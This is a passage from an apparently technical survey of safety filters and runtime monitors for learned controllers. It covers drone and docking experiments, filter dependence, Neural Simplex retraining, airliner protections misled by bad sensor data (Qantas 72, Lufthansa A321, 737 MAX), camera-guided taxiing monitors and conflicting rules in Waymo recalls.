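A more ordinary problem is chatter, the rapid back-and-forth in control commands that a filter's corrections can cause. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this on a small four-rotor drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. A network trained without the filter followed its course poorly once the filter was switched on, because it had never encountered the filter's corrections in training. A network trained with the filter flew more smoothly and tracked the course better.

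Their method makes three changes to training. The filter corrects every command before the simulated drone carries it out. Each run starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe path, so the network doesn't waste time on hopeless positions. The network also loses points in proportion to the size of each correction:

adjusted reward = reward − α (u_req − u_safe)²

Here u_req is the requested command, u_safe is the command the filter outputs, and α is the penalty's weight. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that these changes eliminated violations during training, sped up learning, and improved the final performance of the filtered drone.

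### When filtering costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a safety filter causes no loss of performance. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that keeps the system inside the largest possible safe set, whatever command the network outputs, and leaves that command unchanged if it already does so.

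A perfect filter leaves any safe policy unaltered, so the best score in the filtered environment is at least as good as that of the best safe policy. The filter's output is always safe, so no filtered network can beat the best safe policy, and the two best scores are equal. If training gets within some small amount ε of the best score in the filtered environment, the network and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy, even if the network receives no information about the filter.

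The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the rewards change over time. The same filter must also stay in place after training. The theorem does not cover how long training will take.

For the car, the perfect filter assumes full braking is available and intervenes only when the next state would be unrecoverable. A network trained behind this filter can approach 5.66 seconds, while one trained behind the half-braking filter can't do better than 6.93 seconds, however long it trains. The envelope can therefore still reduce performance, but the theorem shows that all of the unavoidable loss comes from how conservative the filter is. The theorem normally doesn't cover barrier filters, because they change commands that are already safe.

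Perfect filters are hard to build. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their test environment, Safety Gymnasium, provides more than 40 observations, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version used a learned safety score for each state. The other simulated a learned backup manoeuvre and allowed the command only if the simulated car came safely to a stop.

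They tested both on a small simulated car. It drove to a goal among pillars in one task and circled as fast as possible inside a square wall in the other. Over five training runs per task, the filter that simulated the backup allowed no violations. The filter that relied on the learned score allowed some, but fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. The filtered networks scored at least as well as the others on both tasks. On the circling task, the networks trained with the simulating filter learned much faster and scored significantly higher, plausibly because they didn't spend training time driving into walls.

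These results support the theorem's practical implication that controllers should be trained and deployed with the most permissive filter available. But they come from a machine that can simply stop, so a good backup was easy to find. An aircraft or a walking robot would be a harder test.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to contests between two robots. A player's exploitability is how far its result can fall below the value of the game when the opponent plays as well as possible against it. If both players have perfect filters, the best strategies in the filtered game have zero exploitability against other safe strategies. Wu and colleagues trained four-legged Go2 robots to reach the opponent's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In simulation, the filtered robots won more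 often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods and were the hardest to exploit. A real robot also played against a person.

The restriction to safe opponents matters because a strategy that is unbeatable among safe players may not be the best reply to one willing to crash. The method competed well in the experiments, but the filters here were also learned approximations, so the guarantee applies only to an idealised version of the method.

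### Why interventions become routine

Even with a perfect filter, training does not push the network to avoid interventions. Suppose the car with the half-braking envelope has a network that always requests full throttle and a backup that brakes at half force. Once the car reaches the speed limit, the filter must hold it there until the wall. If the filter switches fast enough, the trip still takes about 6.93 seconds, and the filter is active for 4.62 of them, or two thirds of the trip. A network that braked by itself at the right moment would take the same time. Both networks get the same score, so training does not favour the one that brakes, and the one that always requests full throttle is easier to learn.

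Hamilton and colleagues also measured how often networks triggered the filter in the two-dimensional docking task. Networks trained with a switching filter and a stored safe region, but no penalty for interventions, triggered the filter on 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, or 69%. When training deducted points for each intervention, the rate fell to about 1 step in 710.

This matters because every override has some chance of failing. An override that fails once in 10,000 activations gives excellent protection to a pilot who needs it once in a career, but a network that triggers it 100 times a day would crash about every three months.

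In theory, penalising interventions need not reduce performance. Whenever the filter would replace a command, the network could have issued the replacement itself, with the same result and no penalty. The best policy therefore never triggers the filter, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out. In practice, training only approximates the best policy, and they warn that the outcome depends on the weight of the penalty. A slightly imprecise network can avoid penalties by keeping some distance from the limit, which adds a second safety margin to the designer's. The docking runs are consistent with this, since the penalised networks docked about as often as the others but their average run lasted twice as long.

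### Taking the filter away

A network that has always trained with a filter may not be safe without one. Hamilton and colleagues call a network dependent if its score and success rate drop significantly when they remove the filter. The table shows how often the networks docked in two dimensions, with and without the filter used in training.

| Filter during training | Interventions penalised | Docked with filter | Docked without |
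|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, stored region | No | 85% | 83% |
| Switching, stored region | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| Switching, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% |
| Switching, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Barrier, stored region | No | 96% | 23% |
| Barrier, stored region | Yes | 93% | 80% |
| Barrier, simulated backup | No | 96% | 19% |
| Barrier, simulated backup | Yes | 95% | 77% |

The networks in the top row depend on the filter more than they appear to. Without it, they could still dock, but unsafely, breaking the speed limit on two thirds of their steps. With the penalty, the same kind of network broke the limit on about one step in 560.

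Dependence also varied with the task and the random seed. PPO networks trained with a filter in the ordinary way balanced the pendulum equally well without the filter. In docking, some of the ten networks in a set-up became dependent and others did not, although they differed only in their random seeds. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries some risk of dependence and that penalties reduce that risk. Penalising violations without a filter was consistently among the best methods, but it allows violations during training.

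The worst results came when the training data recorded the filter's command as the network's action. Although the filter's command is the correct one, PPO networks trained this way almost never docked, and on the pendulum they lasted an average of 65 of the 200 steps without the filter.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues found the same with two other algorithms and a different pendulum. They tested each network from 1,000 starting states without a filter. Networks that had learned from the backup's commands made an unrecoverable request in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. They had been shown only safe commands, so they could not learn which of their own were dangerous. Other networks had learned from their own bad requests, each of which carried a large penalty, while the backup brought the run to a safe end. These networks made no unrecoverable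 requests in any run.

A more recent test found that a filter can also improve performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained networks to choose both a command and how long to hold it, because a controller that sends fewer commands needs less communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average time between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a four-rotor drone. A network can apparently wait longer between commands when a filter is there to catch its mistakes. The comparison does not separate the filter's effect during training from its effect afterwards.

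Dependence on the filter is not a problem in itself if the filter will always be running, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues design for that case. But filters sometimes stop working. Auto GCAS, for example, does nothing when a subsystem it needs has failed. A human pilot can fly on without it, but a network that depended on it would lose its protection when that protection mattered most. An evaluator could ask for test results both with and without the filter, since the test without it shows how much the system's safety depends on the filter.

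### Retraining after an override

In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control after an override until a person re-enabled the primary controller. Phan and colleagues propose Neural Simplex, which corrects the network while the backup is in control.

While the backup runs the machine, the network keeps proposing commands, and a simulator works out what each command would have done. The network receives a large penalty if the command would have led to an unrecoverable state, and the ordinary task reward otherwise. The algorithm updates the network with these examples. Control returns to the network once the machine is far enough inside the envelope, or once a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another override for some time. The monitor and the backup never change, so the safety proof holds throughout.

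Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its backup braked to a stop, turned to a safe heading and drove off slowly enough to stop again. The network had already trained for 5 million steps. Of 10,000 further runs, 456 led to an override, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. They then tested the old and new networks from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped much less, because they were not concentrated on the situations in which the network failed.

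The network did not improve steadily during retraining. After 20,000 updates it issued fewer dangerous commands, but its average score was slightly worse than at the start and more runs timed out.

The other main test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller can't take back an excessive dose, so the most the backup can do is turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the network. The backup overrode it in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a test from 1,000 starting states, the network reached an unrecoverable state every time before retraining and never afterwards.

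The average score also rose to 2.9 times its previous value. Most of that increase came from longer runs, because a run ended when the network made an unrecoverable request. The score per step rose by only about 26%. The starting network was deliberately bad, so the test shows that the method can repair gross errors quickly. The rover is the better guide to the method's effect on a network that is already fairly good.

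Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a monitor's warnings to retrain a network. One of their monitors estimates the time left before a violation and warns when it falls below a threshold. This works even without a model of the machine, but the warnings only supply training examples, and no backup controller takes over when a violation is near.

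### Predictability as a number

None of these methods rewards a network for being easy to forecast. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) does so directly. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss that comes up heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty that each step adds to the system's path over a very long run:

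entropy rate = lim (1/T) H(s₁, …, s_T) as T → ∞

Here s₁ to s_T are the states the system passes through, and H is the entropy of the whole sequence. The method, PARL, trains the network to maximise its reward minus a multiple of the entropy rate. The designer chooses the multiple and so decides how much performance to give up.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a quiet corridor, which always takes 10 seconds, or a busy hall, which takes 9 on average. In the hall, people force it to pass on the left or the right with equal probability, which adds 1 bit of uncertainty to the trip. If the designer gives one bit more weight than one second, the robot takes the corridor, and its trips are one second longer on average. If the corridor were the faster route, the robot would lose no time by being predictable.

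Entropy rate measures how random a system's path is to someone who already knows the probabilities. A low rate doesn't show that a person could forecast the system, or that the system is safe, since a car that always drives into the wall is perfectly predictable. A frozen network with no random element, in a simulator with no disturbances, has an entropy rate of zero however strange its behaviour looks. In that setting, the car that alternates between full throttle and full braking ten times a second is as predictable by this measure as one that brakes smoothly.

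## When the monitor has the wrong picture of the state

The safety proofs so far apply to the state the monitor receives. Sensors never measure the true state perfectly, so a real monitor works from an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the monitor can run its test correctly and still make the wrong decision.

A speedometer that reads 10% low can cause a missed detection. Eight metres from the wall, where the top safe speed is 4 metres per second, a car doing 4.4 shows 3.96 and passes the test. It needs 9.68 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.83 metres per second even though the brakes and the monitor both work. If the speedometer reads 10% high, the error can cause a nuisance activation. At the same distance, a car doing 3.7 shows 4.07, so the backup applies the brakes although the car could still have stopped with more than a metre to spare.

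A filter designed to handle disturbances can still fail if its estimate of the state is wrong. Abate and Coogan calculate their filter's command from the exact current state, so a faulty speedometer could make the filter fail even if it can handle an unexpected slope.

Investigators have examined several simple automatic protections on airliners that received bad data, and these cases are the best evidence of what happens when a monitor is wrong about the state. A human or an ordinary autopilot was flying, rather than a learned controller, so the cases test only the override and the information it works from.

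### A second spike at the wrong moment

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Airbus flight-control computers therefore lower the nose when the measured angle is too large, whatever the pilot commands.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the dive to one of the three units that supplied air data, such as airspeed and angle of attack. That unit was probably putting one measurement's label on another's value, and it sent out the results as valid data.

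The computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of these jumped away from the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid. This worked for a single spike, but on Flight 72 a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers averaged a false reading of 50.6 degrees with a true one of 2.3 and got about 26. Two separate protections responded to that figure with nose-down commands, which added together.

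For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the stick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb back, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The dive injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

A self-check in the computer then found a discrepancy and passed control of the elevators to another computer. But that computer used the same algorithm and commanded a second, weaker dive less than three minutes after the first.

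The crew could have prevented both dives by switching off the faulty unit's air data. They had two minutes before the first dive, but no message or procedure called for this, and they had no reason to connect the many warnings with the flight controls. Airbus issued a procedure eight days after the accident. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second memory from the algorithm and added a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings are inconsistent or oscillate.

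The ATSB found only one dive of this kind in over 28 million flight hours. That rate was within the certification limit for an event of that severity, even though the system's developers had not fully considered what frequent spikes could do.

The ATSB never established what triggered the fault, though one possibility was a high-energy particle striking a chip. In 2025, an A320 briefly pitched down with its autopilot engaged, possibly for a similar reason. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reports that investigators linked the event to solar radiation corrupting data, and that Airbus identified a malfunctioning flight-control computer as a possible factor. European regulators ordered immediate fixes because, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025), such movements could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Corruption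 inside the computer can give a monitor a wrong value even if every sensor is working.

### When the wrong sensors agree

Two of the three air data units on Flight 72 were right. When Airbus developed the A330, it also considered the case where two sensors go wrong together by similar amounts and the computers reject the one correct reading. It judged this "extremely improbable", which is reasonable if sensors fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, a given pair will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But sensors of the same design on the same aircraft fly through the same cold, wet air, so they can fail together.

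On 5 November 2014, it happened to a related type, a Lufthansa A321 that had taken off from Bilbao with 109 people aboard. BFU (2015), the interim report of Germany's air accident investigators, describes how two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze during the climb, when the outside temperature was −35°C. For the next hour and a half, they sent the computers a steady reading of about 4.5 degrees.

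That reading was harmless at first. But the angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster, and during the climb it dropped to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection activated and lowered the nose. He pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, having lost some 4,000 feet. By then the computers had rejected the third sensor, the only one working.

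The crew could resist the protection but not remove it, and had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the third air data unit, which had the good sensor, but this made no difference. They then worked out from the transmitted readings that the other two sensors had probably frozen. About 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off the second unit, which left the computers with too few sources to run the protection. The aircraft then flew normally again, and nobody was hurt.

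*Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, an emergency rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls the result "an airplane pitch down per design". Airbus warned that in some conditions even a full pull on the stick might not stop such a dive. Within five weeks of the incident, European regulators required a new emergency procedure in which crews switch off two of the three air data units. A later FAA rule required airlines to replace certain sensors. The United States did not require new software for the flight-control computers until the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019), more than four years after the incident.

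Frozen sensors can also stop a protection from acting when it should. In November 2008, the crew of an A320 near Perpignan, France, slowed the aircraft to check its low-speed protection. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two of the angle-of-attack sensors when the aircraft was rinsed three days earlier, and the water froze during the flight. The readings stayed at their cruise values while the true angle rose. The protection the crew expected did not activate, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people aboard.

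### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a function called MCAS used only one of them on each flight. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the measured angle was high, so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, a sensor failed shortly after take-off, and its reading came to differ from the other sensor's by about 59 degrees. In both cases, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

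The pilots could override MCAS by moving the tail back with switches on the control column, but it would start again a few seconds later. They could also cut the power to the tail's motor. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight did this and landed safely. The captain of Flight 610, whose manuals did not mention MCAS, countered it more than 20 times without cutting the power. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's hand wheel. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

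Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the column. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is right, so the only safe response is to stop acting. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but on the Lufthansa flight the two frozen sensors formed the majority.

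### A network that estimates the state

Most of the learned controllers described so far received the state as a list of numbers and produced a command. Machines that steer by camera often first use a network to estimate the state from an image. If the monitor relied on the same network, it would miss errors in that estimate. For example, if the network wrongly placed an aircraft on the centre line, the monitor would use that position in its test and let the command through.

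*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design that avoids this. According to the project page at Collins Aerospace, the avionics company where Cofer works, the demonstration used a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing. A neural network estimates the centre line's position from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. The safety rule is to stay on the runway or taxiway. The design also has to avoid unnecessary stops, because a stationary aircraft on a runway is itself a danger.

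Three monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line by other means. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from GPS. Another locates the painted line in the image using conventional edge and pattern detection, and its result can also correct drift in the GPS estimate. The last adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, and the system uses it only when the other two are unavailable. Ranking it last makes sense because an acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds.

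A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. Another component predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Cofer's team generated these two components from formal specifications, together with proofs that they were correct.

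The tests used deliberately bad networks. One had trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another had trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both tests, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides show that the design can work, but they cover only individual runs and give no failure rate.

These tests are also the reverse of the airliner cases, because the network was wrong and the monitor was right. That is the situation the design is meant to handle. To test what happens when the monitor is wrong, researchers would have to corrupt the GPS signal or paint a misleading line on the taxiway.

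Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because the monitor only has to detect whether the aircraft is near the edge, which requires less accuracy than steering. But the monitor must not share the network's weaknesses. A dirty lens would affect both the network and an edge detector using the same camera, but not GPS. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) also describes monitoring for camera-guided taxiing, which covers some failures of the camera itself.

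Another approach is to work out how accurate the network needs to be. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components*, a NASA-hosted paper on taxiing, derives assumptions about the network's behaviour sufficient to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can use them in training and testing, and a monitor can check them during operation. The guarantee holds as long as the assumptions do, even if nobody can prove that the network will always meet them.

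### Avoiding another aircraft

The team later applied the architecture to collision avoidance, using a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose an escape route. The monitor predicts the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, checks whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart, and selects a plan. The demonstrations included encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell and a deliberately faulty network. Cofer gives no separation distances or success rates for them.

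A verification program was used to analyse a collision-avoidance network before operation. It confirmed that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A monitor could catch this error because it results from the two aircraft's positions, not from a misread image.

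The monitor still needs the intruder's position, which in this design comes from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions by radio. If an intruder broadcast the wrong position, the network, the backup planner and the monitor could all use that wrong position. Checking position is easier in taxiing because the aircraft can measure its own position in several ways. The aircraft would need something like radar or a camera to check an intruder's position independently.

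### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Cofer's taxiing design has a fourth monitor, which checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of slides that lists airport images among its test data, describes one way to do this, called conformal anomaly detection. Engineers train a model that scores how unusual an image is, then score a set of ordinary images that they kept out of the training. In operation, the detector compares each new image with that set:

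p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of images in the set, and k is the number that scored at least as high as the new one. With 999 images and an alarm threshold of 1%, the alarm goes off if nine or fewer of them scored at least as high as the new image. If conditions have not changed since the engineers collected the set, at most 1% of new images will cause a false alarm on average.

At 30 images a second, that could still mean a false alarm about every three seconds. Waiting for several unusual images in a row reduces false alarms but delays real alarms.

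The guarantee also doesn't cover how many unfamiliar images the detector will catch. A long afternoon shadow might change the network's estimate without the scoring model rating the image as unusual. Conversely, the network may steer correctly past a type of lorry absent from its training data. The evaluator needs to know whether the estimate is wrong, but the detector only measures how unfamiliar the image is. Cofer gives the detector the modest role of helping the aircraft recover after a temporary order to slow down or halt.

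### Checking whether the measurements fit together

A network can also estimate its own error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), the network finds features in a camera image and gives an expected error, σ, for each one. Apart from a constant, training minimises this quantity for each measurement:

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

Suppose the network's actual error, e, is 4 pixels. The penalty is 8 if the network gave σ as 1 pixel, about 3 if it gave 20, and about 1.9 if it gave 4. Training therefore discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution. The resulting values of σ should be accurate on average for images like the training data, but the network can still give a small σ for an unfamiliar image and make a large error.

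The landing system therefore adds a check adapted from GPS. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. With a fifth, it can check whether all the signals fit a single position, and it raises an alarm if the mismatch is larger than ordinary noise would explain. The same check works for images because the four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates, two more than the six needed to work out the camera's position and orientation.

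This check is much better at catching a single misplaced corner than errors that are consistent with each other. If the network marked the corners of a parallel taxiway instead of the runway, all four might fit a plausible position, and the check would pass. The Airbus computers had the same weakness when two sensors froze at nearly the same angle.

### What protection against bad data costs

For small errors, the designer can add a margin. Suppose the car's distance reading may be wrong by half a metre and its speed reading by 0.2 metres per second. When the sensors show 8 metres, the monitor has to use 7.5 and intervene at a measured speed of 3.67 metres per second instead of 4. On most trips, it will intervene earlier than necessary. No useful margin would have covered the spike on Flight 72, which was wrong by 48 degrees.

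Better self-tests can catch large errors at the source, but they use computing time. After the Qantas accident, the manufacturer of the air data unit tried having the unit compare the data and labels it sent with those it should have sent. The ATSB reports that this slowed the unit's most frequent tasks, so the manufacturer improved an existing test instead.

Waiting for confirmation delays the response to a real emergency. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection acted only after the measured angle of attack had been too high for two seconds, even if the aircraft really was about to stall. The computers rejected any unit whose spike lasted longer than one second, so repeated spikes could not trigger the protection near the ground.

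The monitor can also stop acting when its data may be unreliable, as MCAS and Auto GCAS now do when a check fails. Zheng and colleagues recommend designing learned perception to support this. For example, a component that detects a pedestrian should also report its uncertainty and the conditions under which the result is valid, and report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. But not acting is acceptable only if the primary controller can operate safely without the monitor for a while.

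Otherwise, the designer needs a backup that still works when much of the state is unknown. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a halt without knowing where it is, but in flight even a simple roll and pull-up requires a reliable measurement of which way is up.

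## Hazards that the envelope leaves out

If every sensor reads correctly and the safety proof contains no mistakes, the machine never leaves its constraint set. It can still hurt somebody, because the people who chose the rules that define that set may have missed a hazard or written a rule that doesn't match what they meant.

Hobbs and colleagues write each rule as a function of the state that must never be negative. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the function is the distance between them in metres minus 30. A designer who forgets a rule gets a larger constraint set, which, if anything, makes the proof easier. Testing the monitor against its own rules won't reveal the omission, because the monitor applies every rule it has.

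### A hazard nobody listed

Some omissions are easy to repair once somebody notices them. Suppose the envelope leaves out a ditch 2 metres in front of the wall. The car's state already includes its position, so the designer only has to move the limit from the wall to the ditch. The top safe speed at 8 metres from the wall then falls from 4 to 3.46 metres per second.

A flooded road is harder to account for, because the car's position and speed contain no information about water. The designer needs a new variable for the water's depth, a sensor to measure it and a model of how the car moves through water, and must then compute a new envelope.

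Designers can also list a hazard but specify the wrong response to it. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis, according to a letter from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect. On faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop when it detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross. Adding flooding to a list of hazards would not have helped, because the cars could already detect it.

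### Rules that need a memory

A stop sign requires a car to stop before it enters the junction. A car crossing the line at 2 metres per second has obeyed the sign only if it stopped first. Its position and speed are the same whether or not it stopped, so no region of positions and speeds can express the rule.

Temporal logic, the formal language that Alshiekh and colleagues used for their shields, can express it with terms such as "until" and "eventually". The rule becomes:

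(not in the junction) until (stopped at the line)

This kind of "until" doesn't require the car ever to stop, as long as it stays out of the junction. Hobbs and colleagues mention temporal logic as an alternative but work with rules about the current state. Engineers can often convert a temporal rule into a rule about the current state by adding a memory to the state. Here they would add a yes/no variable for whether the car has stopped, and forbid every state in which the car is in the junction and the variable is "no". The envelope methods then work again, but each yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations, so ten such rules multiply it by 1,024.

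The car must also remember a traffic officer's signal, since the signal stays in force when a lorry passes between them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's two November recalls came after a collision in which the car had followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer.

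A monitor cannot detect a violation of a rule that only requires something to happen eventually. A car that must eventually reach a hospital does not break the rule at any particular moment, because it might still arrive later. If the car has a deadline or a limited amount of fuel, the monitor can check whether the car can still get there.

### Safe driving that ruins the mission

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that makes this check in a highway simulator. Each mission has checkpoints to pass, a goal to reach, restricted regions to avoid and a fuel budget. The monitor predicts the car's path under the planner's command for a fixed number of steps. It rejects any command that would bring the car too close to a collision or the edge of the road, or make the mission impossible. A fallback controller then keeps the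 car in its lane and slows it down.

Tsai and Hariri compared six set-ups over 108 runs each, with three checkpoint layouts and varying traffic. They deliberately made the planner fail, so that it skipped checkpoints, drove through restricted regions or lost too much time to finish within its budget. A vehicle can follow commands like these and still drive safely.

| Check on the planner's commands | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Entered a restricted region | Fallbacks per run |
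|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Driving safety, Simplex | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety, open-source filter (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The zeros for detection are unsurprising, since a monitor with no information about checkpoints can't detect that the car has missed one. The monitor that checked the mission rules only for the present state detected 41% of the faults and intervened about 30 times per run, but it saved no more missions than having no monitor. It often acted when the mission was already in serious trouble.

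With the full monitor, 27% of the missions still failed. Its forecast simulates the planner's command and not the fallback, so it can't guarantee that the fallback could still complete the mission from the next state. Miller and colleagues found the same weakness in collision avoidance. A fallback that slows the car may itself use up the time available in a tight schedule. The planner in these runs followed hand-written rules. In a small pilot of 36 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri replaced it with a network trained for highway driving, which also did not solve the mission tasks on its own.

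A late parcel harms nobody, but a drone that flies too far to return on its battery will come down on the way back and could hurt someone. Hobbs and colleagues include mission failure among the losses that a safety requirement may have to prevent.

### When two rules conflict

Suppose an aircraft is flying up a valley at 100 metres per second. The ground ahead and to the right is too steep to climb over, and there is a geofence 700 metres to the left. The only way out is to turn back to the left. The aircraft needs 1,177 metres of width to turn round in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, so it must either cross the fence by 477 metres or fly into the hillside.

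A filter that treats both rules as absolute has no permitted command left. Ranking the constraints solves this. The filter first discards every command that leads into the ground, then picks the remaining command that crosses the fence by the shortest distance. This second step makes the aircraft turn as tightly as it can. A 45-degree bank might also miss the ground, but the aircraft would cross the fence by 1,339 metres.

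Adding up penalties is less reliable. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 points for hitting the ground and 1 point for each metre beyond the fence. If an aircraft can bank at 60 degrees, turning away from a hillside incurs 477 points, so the filter correctly makes the turn. If a heavier aircraft can bank only at 45 degrees, turning would incur 1,339 points, so the filter would let it hit the hillside instead.

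A combined envelope can avoid such conflicts only if the designer knows both rules in advance, and a new rule can appear during operation. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules for driverless vehicles in April. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can now draw a geofence and have a company direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A car already inside can't comply immediately, so it needs that time to leave. If it is stuck behind a fire engine, it may be able to leave in time only by driving over the pavement, and somebody has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

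Waymo's cars had a conflict like this in 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed, describes features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The cars must also stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

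Both features existed before that release, and the conflict appeared only when a different part of the software changed. Waymo responded by ranking staying still for the school bus above getting out of the way. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether this update had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed it.

### What a car may assume about other drivers

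No envelope can protect a car from everything other people might do. When a car is in the middle lane of a busy road, a driver alongside can swerve into it at any moment. If a monitor had to allow for every possible movement of every other car, it would find no safe states on that road.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a way round this in 2017. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to guarantee that a car never causes a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. RSS turns a careful driver's duties into formulas. The car must not run into the vehicle in front or cut in recklessly, must give way even to some drivers who don't have right of way, and must take care where its view is blocked. It must also avoid any crash it can without causing another.

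The minimum following distance is:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

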